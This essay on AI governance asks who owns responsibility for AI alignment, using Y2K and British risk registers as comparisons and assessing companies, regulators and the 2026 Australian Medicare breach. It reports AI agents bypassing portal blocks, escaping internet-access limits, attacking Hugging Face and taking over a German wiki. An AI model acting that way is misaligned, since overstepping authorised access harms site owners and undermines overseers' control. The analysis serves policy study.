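In its comments on GAO's report, OMB similarly argued that the Year 2000 problem was much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing and the government has to pay for long-term research. GAO replied that leadership would still help. That is true, but a leader can't set a deadline for research to produce a discovery.

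A bank that ignored its two-digit years would have lost its own customers' records, so it had a strong reason to act once it understood the problem. An AI company may also have a weaker incentive than the bank did, because much of the harm from a badly aligned system could fall on people who have nothing to do with the company.

### Naming owners in advance

Koskinen's council closed after the leap day of February 2000 passed without trouble (Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000)), and the Senate committee disbanded the same day. Closing them was reasonable because the job was finished, but it left nobody responsible for noticing the next problem of this kind. GAO wanted a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, but OMB objected that it already had the authority. GAO considers that Congress largely settled the matter in 2002 with a law that created an office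 for electronic government inside OMB.

Britain tries to name an owner for each kind of emergency before it happens. A lead department has to plan for the emergency, run the response and organise the recovery. Since 2008 the government has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The register describes a reasonable worst case for each risk and scores how likely and how damaging it would be. The 2025 edition covers about ninety risks, such as pandemics, floods and cyber attacks.

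AI doesn't have a scored entry of its own among these emergencies. The 2023 register listed it as a "chronic" risk, meaning a slower one that gradually weakens a country or makes other dangers worse. In July 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is the lead department for AI.

Being the lead gives a department a duty but no new budget or legal powers. The science department has money for AI safety and funds an institute that tests advanced models. But ministers announced the first £100 million for that work in April 2023, some months before AI appeared in the register, so the listing can't have been the reason. A register is still useful because it settles which department must attend meetings about a risk, and makes it harder for a department to say later that it thought someone else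 was responsible.

The American version deals only with the largest dangers. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of such risks. They must then prepare a plan for looking after the population in a catastrophe and test it in an exercise. The assessment, which RAND published in October 2024, covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI.

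The act set aside no money and gave neither official new power to prevent the six dangers. It mainly makes them responsible for what happens after a disaster. That makes sense for a supervolcano, which nobody can stop. But most of what anyone can do about an AI disaster has to be done beforehand, and FEMA has no say in how companies train their models.

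## Who answers for AI alignment in 2026

In 2000 nobody was even partly responsible for keeping AI systems to what their makers intend. By December 2026 company boards, government institutes, a European regulator and the head of American intelligence all have some connection with that work. None of them meets all four conditions for owning a risk: a duty, the means, the powers and having to answer for failure. The European Commission comes fairly close, but only for models that companies put on the European market. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have far more money and control than anyone else, and they still decide most questions about alignment themselves.

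### Companies founded to take charge

OpenAI and Anthropic both began partly as answers to the question of who should handle the risk. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit. They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit, so that it wouldn't have to earn money for shareholders. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and start helping it, if that rival got close to building artificial general intelligence first.

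Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. The company's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* explained that some of the worst problems may appear only in the most capable models, so people who want to study them have to build such models and sell access to pay for the work. Wei Dai believes that people who took on the problem this way ended up fuelling a race. Whether or not he is right, they took responsibility for it when no government wanted to, though because the companies had assigned themselves the job, they could also change it.

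OpenAI came closest to making someone responsible for alignment in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members elsewhere. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the share of computing power it was promised. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise, since OpenAI had made it to its own staff.

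OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October 2026 that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power went to improving alignment, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). That is probably much more computing power than the 20% of 2023, because OpenAI has far more computers now. Outsiders can't check the figure or tell how much of the work is about controlling very capable systems and how much is about making products follow instructions.

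OpenAI and Anthropic both have people whose job includes saying no. A committee of the OpenAI non-profit's board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on keeping that arrangement when OpenAI restructured in 2025. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety policy, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors. The power to halt a release is substantial, but it does little about models that misbehave during training or testing, as several did in 2026.

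### Promising to pause, and pausing

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect in February 2026 weakened that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals will build the dangerous system anyway, with one fewer careful company to influence how they do it. This is the version of the volunteer's dilemma in which a lone volunteer's sacrifice doesn't prevent the harm. But the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop when competitors are close behind, and they are most likely to be close behind when a race is at its most dangerous.

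Six months later both companies paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August Anthropic said it had stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

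OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of tools with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved a model due for release in October, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

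These pauses must have been expensive, and they count against the view that a company will never put alignment ahead of sales. But they came after things had already gone wrong. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had better safeguards, and it did not need anyone else's agreement to do so.

### Can developers do the job alone?

The main argument for leaving alignment to the developers is that nobody else can do the work. A model gets its aims, or whatever it has instead, during training. Only the developer has the complete training records, the unreleased models and enough computers to experiment on them. A government could write a good rule against misaligned models without knowing how to make an aligned one.

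OpenAI told Australians that it was searching around 50,000 terabytes of data for past incidents, with help from its own models, on about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A year at that rate would cost about $180 million, more than the NTSB's regular budget request of $145 million for 2027.

The case against leaving alignment to AI companies is that a company that profits from releasing a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether it is safe. Even honest people can misjudge the risk, because when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with alignment, they tend to accept the answer that lets them carry on.

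A similar conflict affects what companies disclose. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about a group of its agents taking over a German site. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* adds that the company discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters had written about it. OpenAI then admitted that it needed to be more open, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training or testing. It was right about the lack of a standard, but it could have disclosed the incident without one.

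The people who do a piece of work don't have to be the ones who judge it. Drug companies run most trials of their own drugs, because they have the drugs and the money, but a regulator decides whether the drugs can be sold. Only AI developers can align their models. That is a good reason to give them a duty to do it, but not to let them decide when they have succeeded.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug regulator can count how many patients recovered, and alignment has no such measure. An outside judge might have to rely on the same uncertain tests as the company, and could end up approving whatever the company submitted. Still, a judge without shares in the company would have less reason to interpret uncertain results in its favor.

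### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees often know about a problem before outsiders do, and they have occasionally tried to act as a group. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter asking the companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. In July 2026, employees published another, "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed of AI development. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed in September. The letter may have encouraged him to write it, although the break-ins that summer would have been reason enough.

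Employees who are hard to replace can evidently overrule a board, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. When the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he was back within days. But they were acting to restore a chief executive, at a time when many of them were about to sell shares. It would probably be harder to get 700 people to jeopardize their own income over a risky training run.

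Employees also have no duty to speak up about alignment beyond what their jobs include, and nobody can blame a particular engineer for not signing a letter. They are useful for giving warnings and occasionally slowing their companies down.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match it. Placing evaluators inside the companies could be a considerable improvement, because they now mostly see a finished or nearly finished model for a short time. From inside, they could see what happens during training.

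How much an evaluator helps depends on the terms of the work. One who needs the company's permission to publish, or whom the company can dismiss, is in much the same position as an employee. Even an independent evaluator might only be able to recommend stopping a run. That has some value, since a company would find it awkward to explain later why it had ignored the advice, but someone still needs the authority to insist that the run stop.

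### What governments have to do

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They test models by agreement with the companies. The British institute is much better funded and has published a lot of useful work, but neither institute has the duty or the power to stop the release of a misaligned model.

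The European Union has gone furthest towards a duty to prevent harm. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies with the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including those that arise during development, and to report serious incidents. These requirements cover alignment at least in part, since the act's introduction mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, requiring changes, keeping models off the European market, and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

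The Commission can therefore do more than receive reports. Its main weakness is that it can act only on models that companies want to sell in Europe. It can't switch off a training run in California, though the prospect of losing European customers might persuade a company to do so. It also has a modest number of technical staff to check the work of companies that can pay much more. The law requires developers to mitigate a risk that nobody knows how to remove, so the Commission will have to decide how much mitigation is enough.

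American states have focused on transparency. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who report such dangers. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

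California's duty to follow a published plan is stronger than a duty to file reports, but the company writes the plan. The company can also change the plan, as Anthropic changed its policy in February, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. State officials can hold a company to its promises without having to judge whether those promises would prevent a disaster.

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes it as a commitment to self-police, which President Trump called "morally binding".

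Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the stock market regulator, leads it. The announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), assigns the force to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect Americans' interests. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

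Clayton has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities and the government's proper role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend better responses under existing powers. The force is a coordinating body, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator.

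Clayton's formal role resembles that of John Koskinen, the Year 2000 coordinator, who also reported to the President and relied on other people's departments. But Koskinen only had to get the computers fixed, whereas Clayton's instructions make staying ahead the first priority, and a model that isn't ready might have to be delayed. Clayton doesn't accept that there is a conflict. He told the Wall Street Journal that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks, particularly those from adversaries. That might be true of an enemy's weapons, but it is harder to see how being first would make America's own models do what their makers intend.

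Here is how the main claimants do on the four-part test in December 2026:

| Claimant | Duty | Means | Powers | Who they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | To mitigate serious risks in the EU; to follow their own plans in California | Very large | Can stop training or withdraw a model | Boards and investors, and regulators in some places |
| Their employees | None beyond their own jobs | Knowledge, but no budget | Can refuse, resign or speak out | Their employers |
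| Embedded outside evaluators | Whatever they agree with the company | Depends on the agreement | Can advise, and perhaps publish | Depends on the agreement |
| British and American institutes | To test and advise | Moderate in Britain, smaller in the U.S. | None over developers | Their governments |
| European Commission | To enforce the AI Act | A modest technical staff | Can require changes, fine, and keep a model off the market | European Parliament and courts |
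| California | To receive reports and enforce companies' plans | Existing state offices | Can seek penalties in court | Legislators and voters |
| Super Intelligence Force | To coordinate and to write a report | Borrowed from agencies | Only those agencies already have | The President |

New York will probably look much like California once its law takes effect. The White House accord isn't in the table because it is an agreement between claimants and doesn't create a body with its own duty.

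### An agent on the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (Some accounts say 18 June, probably because it was still that date in America.) OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The portal blocked some of the information, but the agent gained access anyway. The files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

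The Australian government called this misalignment. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for its review describes a non-public model "undertaking mis-aligned activity". The harm was small, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The incident is therefore a fairly easy test of who takes responsibility, because no one died and no one disputes that it happened.

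In November Australia's Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, released almost a hundred pages of emails and messages about the breach, which a senator had requested. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
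| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Nobody noticed the breach as it happened. OpenAI found it after the attack on Hugging Face, when it began searching old test and training runs, and might not have looked without that attack. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian systems didn't detect the breach and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that without OpenAI's email the agency might never have found out.

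OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. It sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that his colleagues had seen the matter as a technical one and looked for technical people to contact. That is a believable account of how a security team thinks, but it also suggests that nobody at OpenAI was responsible for working out what the company owed a government whose website its agent had broken into.

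The Australian side lost time too. The agency's staff checked the news before passing it up, and it took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, two national cybersecurity bodies and Australia's AI Safety Institute. But 83 of the 97 days passed before Australia received the email, and OpenAI knew for about a third of those 83 days.

Albanese spoke for the government within days of hearing about the incident, and complained directly to Altman. On 6 October Kwon flew to Sydney and began his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman had declined to appear. OpenAI answered for the incident in the sense that it sent a senior person to explain it to elected politicians, though the law did not require it to send anyone.

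It is harder to find a duty that OpenAI broke. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian Federal Police hadn't received a formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action at that stage. When reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. Services Australia had an ordinary duty to protect its website, but no Australian body had a duty to make sure OpenAI's agent behaved properly.

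The newer laws elsewhere might not have covered it. California's law applied to OpenAI in June, but most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The others involve a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Looking at some unpublished statistics probably doesn't qualify. The European definition of a serious incident also mostly covers serious harm. OpenAI did file a report with EU regulators about the German site (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026). The company may read its European duties broadly, or it may have preferred not to argue about them at the time.

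Reporting laws can reasonably leave out trivial faults, since every model makes mistakes. But small incidents are where people would learn that a model bypasses refusals to get an answer, and it would be better to learn this from an incident at a statistics portal than from one at a power station. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and said it would create an AI safety regulator able to impose large penalties. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would create a legal duty to prevent misaligned behaviour, and prosecutors wouldn't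 have to show that anyone at the company had intended the harm.

So far these are only plans. Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the government should "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, so if an identical breach happened in December 2026, OpenAI would be no more obliged to report it than it was in June.

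OpenAI's practices have changed faster than the law. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm if they misuse the internet, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. It has notified more than a hundred organisations worldwide. Supporters of voluntary arrangements could fairly cite these changes. But it took an angry prime minister to bring them about, and future incidents may involve countries that OpenAI has less reason to please.

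### One owner or several

Replacing the many partial owners with one body would make responsibility clearer, but it would also create a single point of failure. Companies would know whom to call, and the public would know whom to blame after a failure. Developers also complain that a patchwork of state laws is costly to follow, and in December 2025 Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. But if the United States had only the Super Intelligence Force, for instance, the same body would be responsible for both alignment and winning the AI race.

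The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping agencies in a well-known 1969 article. Engineers put several brakes on a train because each might fail, and he thought governments should have backups too, instead of treating all duplication as waste. If three inspectors each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous model in a thousand.

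Scott Sagan, who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, explained in 2004 why this often goes wrong. Diffusion of responsibility may make people check less carefully when they know others are checking too. If each of the three inspectors relaxes enough to miss half of the dangerous models, together they miss one in eight, which is worse than one careful inspector. Safeguards can also share a hidden weakness and all fail at once. And people who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

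Having several owners therefore seems safer only if each has a separate task that it can't pass to the others. Aviation in the United States works roughly this way, with the NTSB required to find out why an aircraft crashed and the Federal Aviation Administration required to decide who may fly. For alignment, a developer could be required to make its models safe, an outside evaluator to look for failures and report them, and a regulator to decide whether training or a release may go ahead. If all three had only a general responsibility for safety, each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the problem.

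The hidden shared weakness Sagan described already exists in AI oversight. Four Australian bodies with an interest in cybersecurity or AI heard nothing about the Medicare breach for nine days because they all depended on one inbox at Services Australia, which in turn depended on OpenAI. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento also learn about misbehaviour in training mostly from the company concerned. If a developer overlooks one incident in twenty, every regulator that relies on its reports will miss that incident too. Adding another regulator wouldn't help, but an evaluator inside the company might, if the company couldn't stop him from telling the regulators what he saw.
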